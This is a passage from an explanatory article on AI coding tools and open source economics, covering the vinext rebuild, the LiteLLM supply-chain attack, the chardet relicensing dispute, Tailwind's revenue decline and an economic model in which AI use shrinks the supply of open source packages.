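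Willison soon added a correction, because the maintainer had written that the proposal to move the tests was "more of a joke" and that moving them would slow down development. A companion proposal, to translate the source code into Traditional Chinese so that AI agents couldn't copy it, was also a joke. The maintainer added that the company's value lay in making good product decisions, and that tldraw might eventually become "a vibe coded alternative to tldraw".

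The tests seem to have stayed public. A mirror of tldraw's repository includes a test file that Ruiz (2026) committed in June, as part of a change that rebuilt some of the tests around a written specification. Tests and a specification are what an AI needs to rebuild a library, so the change made tldraw easier to copy.

Next.js moved even further in that direction. In March 2026, *Next.js Across Platforms* (Lai and Kasper, 2026) announced that other hosting companies could use the Next.js test suite to check whether Next.js worked properly on their servers. Netlify, one of those companies, says the suite has more than 9,000 tests. The announcement also introduced a stable way to adapt Next.js to other servers, so there is less reason to rebuild it. The Next.js team had published its first proposal in April 2025, so this wasn't simply a reaction to vinext.

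#### Cal.com

Cal.com, which makes meeting-scheduling software, closed its source code. In the April 2026 post *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, Pumfleet (2026) gave security as the only reason. AI tools can now search a public codebase for flaws systematically, and Pumfleet compares publishing the code to giving attackers "the blueprints to the vault". The post doesn't mention competitors using AI to copy the product.

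The company kept a reduced version public as Cal.diy. Williams writes in *Moving to closed-source* that it lacks business features such as team accounts and automated reminders. Cal.com also changed this version's licence from the AGPL to the MIT licence. The AGPL requires anyone who offers a modified version as an online service to share their changes, while the MIT licence lets people do almost anything with the code. A company worried mainly about copying would probably not have loosened the licence, at least for the scheduling engine, which remains in Cal.diy.

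Other companies disagree that secrecy helps. Discourse, which makes forum software, published a post titled *Discourse is Not Going Closed Source*. One person replied on Discourse's forum that hiding code doesn't fix its existing flaws and stops outsiders from helping to find them.

### Replacing small libraries

Few developers need their own web framework, but many more have a project that installs a whole library for two or three functions that an assistant could write in a minute.

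Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, suggests using language models to "yoink" simple functions into a project instead of installing a library for them, for security reasons, according to *Andrej Karpathy Warns of "Software Horror" After Massive Python Supply Chain Attack*. Rhodes, in *PyPI supply chain attack via litellm and the dependency risk problem*, also describes this as a preference for cases where the logic is simple.

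Karpathy was responding to the March 2026 attack that put password-stealing code into LiteLLM. People and automated systems downloaded the two poisoned versions 46,996 times in the 46 minutes they were on PyPI, according to an analysis by Daniel Hnyk that Willison (2026) summarises. Another 2,337 packages depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them had version requirements that allowed the poisoned versions. A developer could have installed the malware through one of these packages without having heard of LiteLLM.

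The attack appears to have begun with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used (Willison, 2026). The malware was discovered quickly because a mistake in it crashed a computer, and Karpathy believes it would otherwise have gone unnoticed for much longer (InfoQ, 2026). Reading the project's source code on GitHub wouldn't have revealed the malware because, according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, only the package on PyPI contained it.

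An attacker who steals a library maintainer's password can't use it to change a function inside the project. Removing a library also removes all the packages that only it needed. But replacing only a few packages reduces the risk only slightly. Rhodes writes that a medium-sized machine-learning project can easily have more than 200 indirect dependencies. Suppose a project has 200, and each independently has a 0.1% chance (an invented figure) of being compromised in a given year. The chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.999<sup>200</sup>, or about 18%. Replacing 20 of them with generated code lowers it to about 16.5%.

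A project can also protect itself with less work and keep its libraries. It can pin its dependencies, meaning that it accepts only exact versions, and check that each downloaded file is identical to one it has used before. Another option is to wait a few days before installing any new release. Even a one-day wait would have avoided the poisoned LiteLLM versions. Waiting works only if somebody else discovers the malware first, and it can delay urgent security fixes.

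### Copies that receive no fixes

Generated replacements, like pasted code, don't receive a library's later fixes automatically, and keeping even two copies up to date takes effort. While Cal.com maintained its public and private repositories in parallel, its engineers copied security fixes in both directions, according to Williams. Those engineers knew that both copies existed, but a developer who has replaced 30 small libraries over several years may not remember which functions came from where.

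Which fixes the copy includes also depends on how the assistant makes it. If the assistant takes the functions from the library's source, the copy includes every fix made up to that day, along with any undiscovered flaws. If it writes new functions from a description, it may leave out fixes that were never documented, as happened with caching in vinext.

New code can also avoid the original's flaws. In May 2026 Vercel and the React team disclosed a dozen vulnerabilities in React and Next.js. Cloudflare reports in *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026) that the latest version of vinext had none of them, in some cases because it lacked the affected feature. Cloudflare still made vinext's setup command require a patched version of React, because vinext uses React as a dependency. A flaw in one company's private date parser exposes only that company,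 rather than all the users of a popular library at once, but hardly anyone else will look for it.

Testing is also less efficient when everybody has a separate copy. If 1,000 teams each spend five hours testing their own version of the same utility, together they spend 5,000 hours on work that one library's maintainers could have done once.

### A five-year example

The comparison at the start of the work involved in writing and reusing code applied to new code. Replacing a library that a project already uses is a little different, because the team has already found it and fitted it into the program. The invented figures below are the hours of work for a single company over five years for two libraries, a 200-line utility and a large web framework.

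| | Utility: keep library | Utility: replace | Framework: keep library | Framework: replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing with AI | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| Testing and review | 0 | 5 | 0 | 800 |
| Updates and upkeep | 5 | 5 | 300 | 2,500 |
| Expected security losses | 10 | 1 | 100 | 500 |
| Total | 15 | 12 | 400 | 3,900 |

The 10 hours of security losses for the utility assume an average loss of two hours a year, based on a 1% chance each year of an incident that takes 200 hours to clean up.

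Replacing the utility saves 3 hours, and the whole saving comes from security. If waiting before each update halved the library's expected losses to 5 hours, keeping it would take 10 hours and be the better choice. The difference is small enough that a team could reasonably decide based on its habits or how much it dislikes updates.

Rebuilding the framework would take far more time than keeping it. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, that would save only 100 of the 3,900 hours, and the other 3,800 would still have to fall by almost 90% to match the library. Agents may eventually achieve that, since they can also review code and fix bugs. Until then, a company that only wants a website is better off keeping the framework.

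Cloudflare's position is different because many customers can benefit from one rebuild. If a rebuild saved each customer 10 hours, 390 customers would justify 3,900 hours of work, even without extra hosting revenue. But to reach those customers, Cloudflare had to publish vinext as a library. For large pieces of software, AI may therefore lead to more competing libraries before it leads to every company writing its own.

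### Whether a rewrite escapes the original licence

Cloudflare could port Next.js's tests openly because Next.js has the permissive MIT licence. Rewriting is more contentious when the original licence imposes stricter conditions. The best-documented dispute concerns chardet, a Python library that detects a text file's character encoding. Mark Pilgrim released it in 2006 under the LGPL, which lets any program use the library but requires modified versions of it to keep the same licence.

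Dan Blanchard, who has maintained chardet since 2012, had Claude rewrite it in five days and released the new version under the MIT licence on 2 March 2026. The old licence, the LGPL, had kept chardet out of Python's standard library. The new version was also much faster. According to Meeker's *The Chardet Controversy*, Pilgrim objected publicly two days later. He argued that Blanchard knew the old code too well for the rewrite to count as independent, and that using a "fancy code generator" gave Blanchard no additional rights (Corbet, 2026, *The relicensing of chardet*).

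The traditional way to avoid this objection is a clean room, in which one team describes what a program does and a second team, which has never seen its code, writes a new one. Blanchard acknowledges that the chardet rewrite only approximated this. Claude had seen chardet in training and could describe its design from memory. Blanchard had told Claude not to look at the old code, but Claude's subagents later read one 567-line file in full. Blanchard had written most of that file, and by then Claude had already finished the part of the rewrite that detects encodings.

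Blanchard's main defence is that the new code isn't a copy. JPlag, a plagiarism-detection program, measured an average similarity of 0.04% between versions 6 and 7, and a maximum of 1.3%. Most earlier pairs of consecutive versions had averages above 80%. The design also changed, from dozens of detectors running side by side to 12 steps that process the text in sequence.

Corbet explains that low similarity may not be enough, because a translation of chardet into another programming language would also score very low, yet most people would agree that it derived from the original. Richard Fontana, who co-wrote version 3 of the LGPL, nevertheless saw no basis so far for requiring chardet 7 to use that licence. In a comment quoted by Willison (2026), he noted that nobody had identified protected material from the old versions in the new one.

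When Blanchard wrote his account, no court had ruled on a rewrite made with AI. Some people who distribute chardet are being careful. On a Fedora (2026) mailing list, a volunteer who packages it for that version of Linux said he could stay on chardet 6 for quite a while.

The dispute was unusually visible because Blanchard kept the name of a library with more than 130 million monthly downloads. A company that has an assistant rewrite three LGPL functions for internal use faces much the same question about whether its code is a copy, but the original author will probably never see the rewritten code.

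## Tailwind CSS: rising downloads, falling documentation traffic and revenue

AI can also reduce the income of a library's maker without anyone rewriting the library. The best-known example is Tailwind CSS, a free library for styling web pages. Its maker, Tailwind Labs, found most of its customers among people reading the documentation. Use of the library kept growing, but fewer people read the documentation.

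### How the free library sold paid components

CSS is the language that controls how web pages look. With Tailwind, developers style a page by adding short class names to its elements. This line makes a blue button with rounded corners and white text:

```html
<button class="rounded-lg bg-blue-600 px-4 py-2 text-white">Save</button>
```

Some Tailwind class names are hard to guess. In CSS, `font-style: normal` turns off italics, but the Tailwind class is `not-italic`. Codeminer42's *How AI Wiped Out 80% of Tailwind’s Revenue* describes frequent searches for phrases like "flex tailwind". These searches led developers to Tailwind's documentation, where they could discover the company's paid product, Tailwind Plus.

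Tailwind Plus is a collection of ready-made website templates and components. Gooding (2026), in *Tailwind CSS Announces 75% Layoffs as LLMs Reshape OSS Business Models*, gives the price as $299 for one person or $979 for a team of up to 25. Customers paid once for lifetime access, including later additions.

### What the founder reported

In November 2025 a developer offered to add an llms.txt file to Tailwind's website to make the documentation easier for AI tools to read. Adam Wathan, Tailwind's creator, declined in January 2026. In a GitHub comment that Willison (2026) quotes, Wathan wrote that 75% of the engineering team had lost their jobs the day before because of AI's "brutal impact". Documentation traffic was down about 40% from early 2023 and revenue was down close to 80%, although Tailwind was more popular than ever.

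The 75% cut removed three of the company's four engineers. That left three owners, one engineer and a part-time employee, according to The Decoder's *Tailwind's shattered business model is a grim warning for every business*. Wathan had calculated over the holidays that, if nothing changed, the company would be unable to pay its staff in about six months.

Wathan thought the file might help users but would also give them less reason to visit the site. Gooding points out that AI companies could already collect the documentation by crawling the web, so refusing the file was largely symbolic.

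### Lost visits and lost sales

In an interview for Tighten's *AI's Impact on Open Source Funding*, Wathan describes two separate problems. The first is that developers who get class names from an assistant don't visit the documentation, so fewer of them find out that Tailwind Plus exists. Their websites still use Tailwind, so this is a loss of engagement rather than reuse.

The second is that assistants can generate the components themselves. A developer who might once have bought a prebuilt pricing table can now ask an assistant for one, in which case generated code replaces the paid component. But because AI tools often write Tailwind code, the same request can also increase use of the free library.

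Wathan's figures give a rough idea of how much the first problem can explain. Gooding quotes him as saying that Tailwind was about three times as popular as when documentation traffic peaked. With early 2023 set to 100, the figures are:

| | Early 2023 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of Tailwind | 100 | 300 |
| Documentation visits | 100 | 60 |
| Revenue | 100 | 20 |
| Visits relative to use | 100 | 20 |
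| Revenue per visit | 100 | 33 |

If revenue per visit had stayed the same, revenue would have fallen by 40%. It fell by about 80%, so revenue per visit must have dropped by about two-thirds. Assistants that generate components could have caused this, but so could a change in who visits. For example, the people who stopped coming may have been the most likely to buy.

### Causes other than AI

Wathan said on Startups for the Rest of Us (*What happens when AI starts competing with your open source business?*) that AI was a big part of the reason for the decline in revenue, but not necessarily all of it. Revenue peaked in early 2023, shortly after ChatGPT's release, when developers were still discovering Tailwind or switching to it from other tools. Wathan thinks nearly all of them have heard of it by now, which is a problem for a company that sells lifetime access and needs a steady supply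 of new customers.

Suppose a library has a million users and gains 400,000 in one year and 100,000 in the next. If 2% of new users buy the paid product and nobody buys it twice, sales fall 75%, from 8,000 to 2,000. This happens even though the library has more users than before and AI plays no part.

Market saturation is harder to reconcile with a threefold rise in popularity. If the number of users had tripled since early 2023, Tailwind would have gained twice as many users since then as it had gained before. Part of the growth may instead come from the same developers building more websites, or from people who don't know that their AI tools use Tailwind.

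Wathan also mentions growing competition, including from free open source products. When a developer chooses a free component over one of Tailwind's paid ones, Tailwind loses a sale, but the developer still reuses existing code. Gooding notes that Nuxt, another web development project, made its paid Nuxt UI Pro free after Vercel acquired it.

The timing of the decline doesn't show which cause mattered most. Wathan found that monthly revenue had been dropping by a fairly steady amount, about $15,000 each month. That is a growing percentage loss, from 3% when revenue is $500,000 to 10% when it is $150,000, so it could fit the growing effect we would expect from AI as the tools improved. Monthly figures for the share of documentation readers who bought Tailwind Plus would be more useful.

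Revenue also measures new purchases rather than use of the components. Earlier customers kept their access, so an 80% fall in revenue doesn't mean 80% fewer websites contain paid components. Rob Walling, who interviewed Wathan for the podcast, thinks annual subscriptions would have slowed the decline. Wathan suspects customers would have cancelled anyway once they could generate what they needed.

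### What downloads measure

*Tailwind Labs is joining Shopify* (Wathan, 2026) reports that by September 2026, people and machines were installing Tailwind more than 110 million times a week. This figure measures installs rather than users. Tailwind CSS's sponsorship page offers companies an audience of "tens of millions" of developers, fewer than the number of weekly installs.

Many downloads come from automated builds. When a developer changes a program, a server often sets up a fresh copy to test it and downloads the libraries again. A team that tests 200 changes a week can produce 200 downloads of Tailwind. If coding agents triple the number of changes, the team produces 600 downloads, even though no additional developer or website uses Tailwind. Some servers reuse a saved copy of each library instead, so download counts can also understate use.

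Starry Hope's *Tailwind Layoffs Hit 75% of Team as AI Kills Revenue* put downloads at roughly 75 million a month around the time of the layoffs, or about 17 million a week. Wathan's figure from eight months later is more than six times as high. The two figures may count different things, but even if they don't, the number of websites using Tailwind is unlikely to have grown that fast. Commits on GitHub rose more than fivefold in a year, so extra builds could account for much of the increase in downloads.

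Surveys are better evidence than downloads that Tailwind is widely used, because they count people. Nichols (2026), in *Tailwind finds “stable, long-term home” with Shopify acquisition*, reports that 51% of respondents to the 2025 State of CSS survey used Tailwind, more than used any competing framework. A single year's result can't show whether use is growing.

Koren and colleagues find that Tailwind's weekly npm downloads rose while Stack Overflow questions about it fell. The downloads include automated builds, and Stack Overflow questions were falling in general, so this isn't strong evidence about Tailwind itself. The fall in documentation traffic is stronger evidence, because visits per user would have dropped by 40% even if the number of Tailwind users hadn't grown since early 2023.

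### Sponsors and the sale to Shopify

The layoffs attracted sponsors quickly. Vercel, Gumroad, Google AI Studio, Lovable and Macroscope publicly committed to sponsoring Tailwind on 8 January, according to PPC Land's *Tech giants rush to sponsor Tailwind CSS after devastating layoffs*. Google AI Studio and Lovable let people build apps by describing them, so some of the money came from businesses whose products give people less reason to read documentation. Sponsors get publicity and direct access to Tailwind's developers, who may fix sponsors' bugs first.

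Wathan later told Walling that sponsorship was covering the company's expenses, but he was reluctant to rely on it because sponsors can easily cut that spending and some had joined when doing so was good publicity. The company also began working on ui.sh, a product meant to help AI tools produce better designs.

On 9 September 2026 Tailwind Labs announced that it was joining Shopify, an e-commerce company that had long used Tailwind. Neither company disclosed the price. The library remains free and the same team maintains it, but Tailwind Plus and ui.sh are closed to new customers. The library's funding no longer depends on selling components to people who read its documentation.

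### Other companies and projects

Tailwind isn't the only component seller in trouble. Walling says AI has also heavily affected the few component sellers in TinySeed, a group of startups he works with. Other open source businesses have benefited from AI. Supabase, which sells hosted databases, raised $500 million in June 2026 as AI coding tools drove its growth (Wheatley, 2026, *Supabase raises $500M as AI coding tools drive 'phenomenal' growth*). *The value of open source* (Bleasel, 2026) reports that AI tools create over 60% of Supabase's new databases.

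Not all of those databases will bring in money, but the business model is less exposed because a database has to keep running after the assistant has finished, whereas a pricing table is something the assistant can write into a file. dri.es' *AI is a business model stress test* makes a similar distinction between what people can specify and what has to be kept running.

Few projects have published figures for both use and engagement. Grafana, open source software for monitoring computer systems, is a partial example. In a 2026 conference talk, *The AI Shockwave in Open Source Communities*, Wagner and Allen said they had come to expect the community to grow by 8–18% a quarter. Then, in one quarter, the number of people joining fell by 27%. Visits to the website from search engines were down about 30%, although the number of people and companies using Grafana's software was growing.

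Wagner and Allen attribute the fall mainly to people taking their questions to chatbots. This fits what happened to Tailwind, but their data cover only one quarter at one company, and they gave no usage figures. An audience member complained that Grafana had removed or replaced products, which could have discouraged some newcomers. Experienced members remained about as active as before. Allen compared the community to a country with a falling birth rate, where the shortage of young people takes years to affect the number of workers.

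Other projects may not have noticed a similar change because they don't collect the data. In *Are LLMs decimating web traffic and sponsorship options??*, a thread on the Django web framework's forum, one participant worries about losing sponsors but says Django has no analytics on its main website.

### Newcomers whom maintainers don't see

The team behind stdlib, an open source JavaScript library for scientific computing, spent seven weeks in the winter of 2025–26 interviewing more than a hundred people in and around its community. They were on a training programme that barred them from promoting the library during interviews. The team's *What We're No Longer Seeing* reports that maintainers, contributors and users repeatedly described how AI had changed how people found projects, got help and contributed.

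Mara Averick, who wrote the post, argues that newcomers have become less visible. People who got stuck used to ask for help in public, so maintainers could see them and they could see that the project had a community. Many people read without posting but still knew the community existed, while someone who uses a library through an assistant may not.

The post doesn't give the number of interviewees who described this or the number of newcomers before and after AI. Its main figures come from Grafana and the causal study of Stack Overflow, so they aren't independent confirmation. The interviews are better evidence of what people in open source noticed than of the size of the change.

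#### Bug reports and knowledge of use

Losing contact with users matters even to maintainers who never sold anything, partly because they lose bug reports. When an assistant runs into a bug in a library, it can often write code to get around it. The developer may then never report the bug, so it remains for everyone else.

A drop in bug reports matters more for libraries with fewer users. Suppose a bug affects 500 users and each has a 1% chance of reporting it. The maintainer can expect five reports and will almost certainly get at least one. If assistants lower the chance to 0.1%, the probability that nobody reports the bug is 0.999<sup>500</sup>, or about 61%. A popular library with 50,000 affected users would still get about 50 reports, down from 500, which might even save its maintainers time.

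Maintainers also learn from questions. If twenty people ask how to centre a button, the documentation is probably unclear or the feature is badly designed, and maintainers can't learn that from download counts. Wathan says AI has also changed what good design means, because a plain, descriptive name may now be more useful than one that human programmers enjoy.

#### More contributions to review

The third loss is future contributors, since some people who ask questions eventually help run the project. Agents may partly make up for this by helping people contribute code sooner. At the Grafana talk, an audience member suggested that newcomers could use AI to fix a problem themselves and first meet the community through that fix. Wagner agreed that people might progress faster this way.

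Contributions do seem to be rising, but reviewing them takes time. The stdlib post quotes Franck Nijhof of Home Assistant, a home automation project, as saying "contributors are being amplified, but maintainers are still the verification bottleneck". Talk Python's *AI contributions and maintainer load in open source* describes a pull request that adds 13,000 lines without prior discussion. It also reports that AI-generated submissions overwhelmed the bug bounty program of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, with low-quality reports. Maintainers can therefore receive more bug reports but learn less from them. Bleasel says a growing number of maintainers have stopped accepting pull requests altogether.

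Maintainers can also use agents. Wathan says he asked Claude Code from his phone to add a set of Tailwind classes with tests, and about ten minutes later he had a pull request that looked the way he would have written it. Agents can do some of the routine work that contributors used to do, but he can't learn from them what Tailwind's users need.

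## An economic model in which AI use shrinks open source

Tailwind CSS gained users while its makers lost most of their income. If that happened to many projects at once, fewer people might publish libraries, and everyone who builds on them would be worse off. Koren and colleagues published an economic model of this in January 2026. In the model, vibe coding means an AI agent chooses open source packages and assembles them into a program, often with no contact between the user and the maintainers.

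In the model, the AI agent can't write its own code in place of a package. The model therefore describes how the supply of packages would change if people kept using them but stopped engaging with their maintainers.

### Users and developers without AI

Each user picks one package. Packages differ in quality, *q*, but users also have their own tastes, so the best package doesn't win everybody. The share of users who pick package *k* is:

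$$\text{share}_k = \frac{q_k^{\sigma}}{m_s \, \bar{q}^{\sigma}}$$

Here *m<sub>s</sub>* is the number of packages that developers have shared, and *q̄* is a kind of average of their quality. The exponent σ measures how readily users switch to a better package. If σ is 1.5, a package twice as good as another gets about 2.8 (2<sup>1.5</sup>) times as many users.

Developers receive a reward, π, for each user, which could be a donation, a consulting contract, reputation or a job offer. They invest in building a project before they know how good it will be. Most projects turn out mediocre and a few outstanding, and the chance that quality exceeds *x* is *x*<sup>−γ</sup>. If γ is 3, one project in eight is more than twice as good as the worst possible one, and one in a thousand is more than ten times as good.

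Once developers know a project's quality, they decide whether to share it. Sharing has a fixed cost, τ, so they keep a project private if it would attract too few users to cover that cost. People keep starting projects until the expected profit from sharing one equals the cost of building it. Economists call this free entry, and "entry" here means the number of projects started, *m*.

In the model, existing packages make new ones cheaper to build. Development combines existing software, with weight β, and human labour, with weight 1 − β. If β is 1/3, making the available packages 10% more useful cuts the cost of a new project by about 3%. The number of new projects therefore rises and falls with the number of packages.

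Solving these conditions together gives the number of shared packages:

$$m_s = \frac{\pi}{\tau \Lambda^{\sigma}}$$

Λ is a constant that depends on γ and σ. The number of projects, *m*, doesn't appear. When people start more projects, competition for users increases, so a project has to be better to be worth sharing. In the model, the increase in projects and the higher bar for sharing cancel exactly because of the assumed quality distribution, but they may not cancel for real projects.

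### What AI changes

Users can now work with their chosen package directly or through an AI agent. The share of use that goes through AI, *v*, rises as AI gets more productive. The parameter θ measures how readily people switch between the two ways of using the same package. If θ is 3, half of all use goes through AI when AI is as productive as direct use, and 70% does when AI is about a third more productive.

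Having the AI option makes every package more useful, by a factor of:

$$u = (1-v)^{-1/\theta}$$

With *v* at 0.7 and θ at 3, this is 0.3<sup>−1/3</sup>, or 1.49, so packages are 49% more useful on average. But people who use a package through AI never see the maintainer's website or paid products. Koren and colleagues assume these users bring the maintainer no reward, so the reward per user falls to 1 − *v*, or 30%, of its old level.

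### The results at 70% AI use

The calculation below uses these values:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *v* | Share of use that goes through AI | 0.7 |
| θ | How readily users switch between direct and AI use | 3 |
| σ | How readily users switch between packages | 1.5 |
| β | Weight of existing software in building new software | 1/3 |
| γ | How rare high-quality projects are (higher means rarer) | 3 |

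In the short run, developers build with AI but their users still read documentation and visit websites. The reward per user stays the same and development gets cheaper. Writing η for 1 − β/γ, which is 8/9, entry changes by:

$$\frac{m}{m_0} = (1-v)^{-\beta/(\theta\eta)} = 0.3^{-1/8} = 1.16$$

In the long run, users switch to AI too, and only direct use pays:

$$\frac{m}{m_0} = (1-v)^{1+\beta(1/\sigma-1/\theta)/\eta} = 0.3^{9/8} = 0.26$$

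The full results, as percentages of the level without AI, are:

| | Only developers use AI | Users do too |
|---|---|---|
| Projects started | 116% | 26% |
| Packages shared | 100% | 30% |
| Average quality of shared packages | 105% | 95% |
| User welfare | 105% | 64% |

The lost reward alone would reduce entry to 22%. Cheaper development then raises it by 16%, to 26%. Entry falls by more than the reward does because each missing package makes the next project more expensive.

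User welfare measures how useful the whole collection of packages is. Each package is 1.49 times as useful as before, but average quality is down 5%, and having 70% fewer packages to choose from multiplies welfare by 0.45. Together, these changes reduce welfare to about 64% of its old level (1.49 × 0.95 × 0.45 ≈ 0.64). The loss grows with AI use, as welfare drops from 87% of its old level at 30% AI use to 42% at 90%.

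#### How much reward maintainers could lose

In this example, AI makes a new project only about 12% cheaper to build, which can't make up for a 70% loss of reward. Entry would fall if the reward per user dropped by more than about 11%.

That is a demanding target, because users can be better off with fewer packages if each is more useful. The same equations imply that the reward could fall by about 45% before users were worse off than without AI. At that point there would be 45% fewer packages, and the loss of choice would cancel the gain in usefulness. Protecting users therefore takes much less money than preserving the number of projects.

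### Testing the assumptions

#### All reward comes from direct use

The 70% loss depends on the assumption that maintainers earn only through direct contact with users, but many have other income. Koren and colleagues cite a survey estimating that organisations contribute $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly by paying employees to work on it. An engineer whose employer depends on a library may keep maintaining it regardless of how other people use it.

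The model can allow for this. If part of the reward doesn't depend on how people use a package, the long-run results at 70% AI use become:

| Part of the reward that AI doesn't affect | Packages shared | Projects started | User welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 26% | 64% |
| A quarter | 48% | 46% | 90% |
| Half | 65% | 68% | 114% |
| 84% | 89% | 100% | 144% |

If half of the reward were protected, open source would still lose about a third of its packages, but users would be better off than before AI. The claim that AI makes users worse off is therefore much less robust than the claim that it reduces the number of packages.

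The model also leaves out the time maintainers spend reviewing poor AI-generated contributions, the subject of *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026). If vibe coders create extra work for maintainers as well as bringing them no reward, the loss assumed in the model is too small.

#### A parameter from video games

Nobody has directly estimated σ for open source packages. The value of 1.5 comes from a study of how the variety of video games affected demand for consoles. Packages are probably harder to swap than games, because a program that uses one database library may need rewriting to use another. The value of 1.5 is therefore more likely too high than too low.

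The fall in user welfare depends heavily on σ and γ. The value of γ comes from GitHub stars, which suggest that it is about twice σ, so the two should move together. If σ is 1.2 and γ is 2.4, welfare falls to about 50% instead of 64%. If σ is 2.5 and γ is 5, it falls only to 92%. The number of shared packages falls to 30% of its old level in every case.

The model assumes that θ is larger than σ, meaning that people switch between AI and direct use more readily than between packages. This is plausible, but when only direct use earns revenue, it guarantees that users' welfare falls at every level of AI use. If σ were larger, users would be better off under the same equations.

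#### A fixed number of users

The model holds the number of users constant, which rules out the scale effect. But AI lets people who couldn't build software before do so, and it lets programmers build more. If the number of users tripled and 70% of use went through AI, direct users would still number 90% of what they were before, just enough to keep entry at its old level. Growth on that scale doesn't always sustain a project, though, as Tailwind's falling documentation traffic shows.

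#### Developers who write for themselves

In the model, a project that nobody else uses is worth nothing to its developer. In practice, programmers often write a tool because they need it, then publish it because that takes little extra effort. Their own use already justifies the development, so losing readers gives them less reason to stop than it would in the model. They may still answer fewer questions or skip the documentation, and an abandoned package is of limited use to anyone.

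In the model, AI only makes existing packages easier to build on, but in practice it also reduces the labour of writing a package. If AI halved that labour as well, long-run entry would be about 43% of its old level instead of 26%. Labour would have to fall to roughly a sixth to restore entry fully. Even then, the number of shared packages would stay at 30% of its old level, because that number doesn't depend on how many projects people start.

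#### AI that always uses a package

Every user in the model uses a package, with or without AI, so total reuse can't fall. This is the model's most important limit for studying displacement, because it leaves out cases where an assistant writes code, such as a date parser, instead of importing it. The date package then loses both the user and any reward that use would have brought, including rewards that don't depend on direct contact.

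Adding generated code to the model would probably reduce the number of packages further. It would also make the loss less harmful, because a user who couldn't find a suitable package could have an assistant write the function. Both effects could be large for small utilities. A replacement for a web framework or an encryption library would take a lot of work to test and maintain, so the original model is closer to the choice users face in those cases.

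### Whether AI reduces engagement

Learner's July 2026 article in the Financial Times's weekend magazine, *After the vibe-code revolution, who's going to pick up the garbage*, describes some newer evidence for the economic model's main assumption. Koren's team ran experiments with six coding models. Packages that the models often recommended gained many downloads, but not the engagement that usually sustains maintainers. The article gives no figures, so the size of the gap is unclear.

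Download figures for individual libraries also show use continuing to grow. Probabl's *Data deep dive #1* reports that scikit-learn, a machine-learning library for Python, had more than 2 billion downloads in a year, 93% more than the year before. Downloads grew by about 2.4% a month in the 16 months before Claude Code's release and by more than 5.4% a month in the 16 months after, equivalent to annual growth of about a third and almost nine-tenths. Automated builds could account for much of this growth, but it is still hard to reconcile with a collapse in use.

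GitHub Copilot, an older kind of assistant, seems to have increased engagement slightly. Batikas (2026), in *Generative AI and Market Structure in Open-Source Software*, compared the Python and R versions of 1,351 packages around October 2021, when access to Copilot expanded from fewer than 5,000 people to about 100,000 in a month. Copilot fully supported Python but not R, so the R versions served as the comparison group. Copilot's availability increased downloads of the Python versions by 10.3% and forks (personal copies of a project, often made to change it) by 2.6%.

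This is better causal evidence than the growth in scikit-learn's downloads, and it goes against the idea that any AI use reduces engagement. But at the time, Copilot only completed code as people typed, so developers still had to find and install packages themselves. Forking a project also isn't the same as reading its documentation or buying something.

Batikas also found that AI favoured popular packages, as tests of chat models had. Only packages in the top quarter by number of dependent projects gained significantly more new dependents. When asked to complete import lines, Copilot-like models suggested packages from that top quarter 2.33 times as often as others. In Koren and colleagues' economic model, AI users choose packages by the same rule as everyone else. If agents instead favour established packages, newcomers could struggle to find users even when maintainers get paid for AI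 use.

### Objections to "Vibe Coding Kills Open Source"

The main published criticism is that the paper conflates open source with a business model. Whitacre (2026), in *Fueling Open Source with Vibes & Money*, accepts that Tailwind's trouble is real but describes open source as a way for communities to develop software, sometimes subsidised by companies that sell something related. One kind of subsidy can fail without the community disappearing. A blog post, *Will “Vibe Coding” Kill Open Source?*, also questions whether projects depend on user contact as much as the paper assumes.

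Whitacre also argues that AI brings new energy to open source. OpenClaw, which Peter Steinberger built largely with AI, became the 14th most popular project on GitHub within three months, and Steinberger is handing it to a foundation instead of commercialising it. AI also lets competent developers make contributions they wouldn't otherwise have time for.

OpenClaw is a weak counterexample because people seek it out by name, discuss it and attend meetups about it, which is the kind of direct engagement rewarded in the model. The packages most at risk are the ones an agent installs without anyone noticing. In the model, packages differ only in quality, though its creators acknowledge that AI could produce winners and losers.

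In response to the point about business models, Koren says that developers are also rewarded with recognition. "Every developer wants their package to be popular," he told Learner, and he asked why someone who wants to be popular among humans would write software that only machines use. Learner's own career as a journalist is an example. He released a free tool for tracing the paths of rivers and credits its success for his job at the newspaper. An employer would have been less impressed by a download count alone.

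This makes the assumption broader but harder to test, because reputation is mostly harder to measure than documentation visits or sales. AI may also change what earns recognition, so that developers compete to have agents choose their packages.

### What happened when developers started using AI

The short-run version of the model can be compared with real output. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers, using public activity and internal Microsoft data on who used AI tools. They compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, when fewer people had access to AI.

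The effects shrank at each step between writing code and releasing it:

| | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Commits rose by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30% with every generation of tools combined, including agents that work independently. Demirer and colleagues think human work, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases, limits the gains in the later steps.

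Developers may adopt a new tool just as they start a busy period, which would exaggerate its effect. To check, the researchers applied the same method to Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software. Commits jumped when developers adopted it, but the lasting increase was 23%, compared with 109% for agents working alongside developers. This timing could still explain part of some smaller effects, such as the 20% rise in releases.

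#### More projects, and a smaller share released

In the model's short run, people start 16% more projects but share the same number of packages, so the proportion they share falls by 14%. In the GitHub data, releases rose less than projects did, so releases per project fell by about 13%.

The close match is a coincidence. Demirer and colleagues counted the projects that developers worked on, including old ones, and one project can have many releases. They also measured what happened to individuals who adopted AI, whereas the model describes the whole market after everyone has adjusted. The shared direction is more meaningful. In both the study and the model, AI increases the early stages of development more than it increases finished software. But releases rose by 30% in the study, whereas sharing does not increase in the model.

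App store data cover whole markets. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, and new Chrome extensions roughly doubled from 2023 levels. Yet total use of newly released apps in their first three months didn't rise. The share of new iPhone apps that received fewer than ten ratings in those three months grew from about 79% to 86%.

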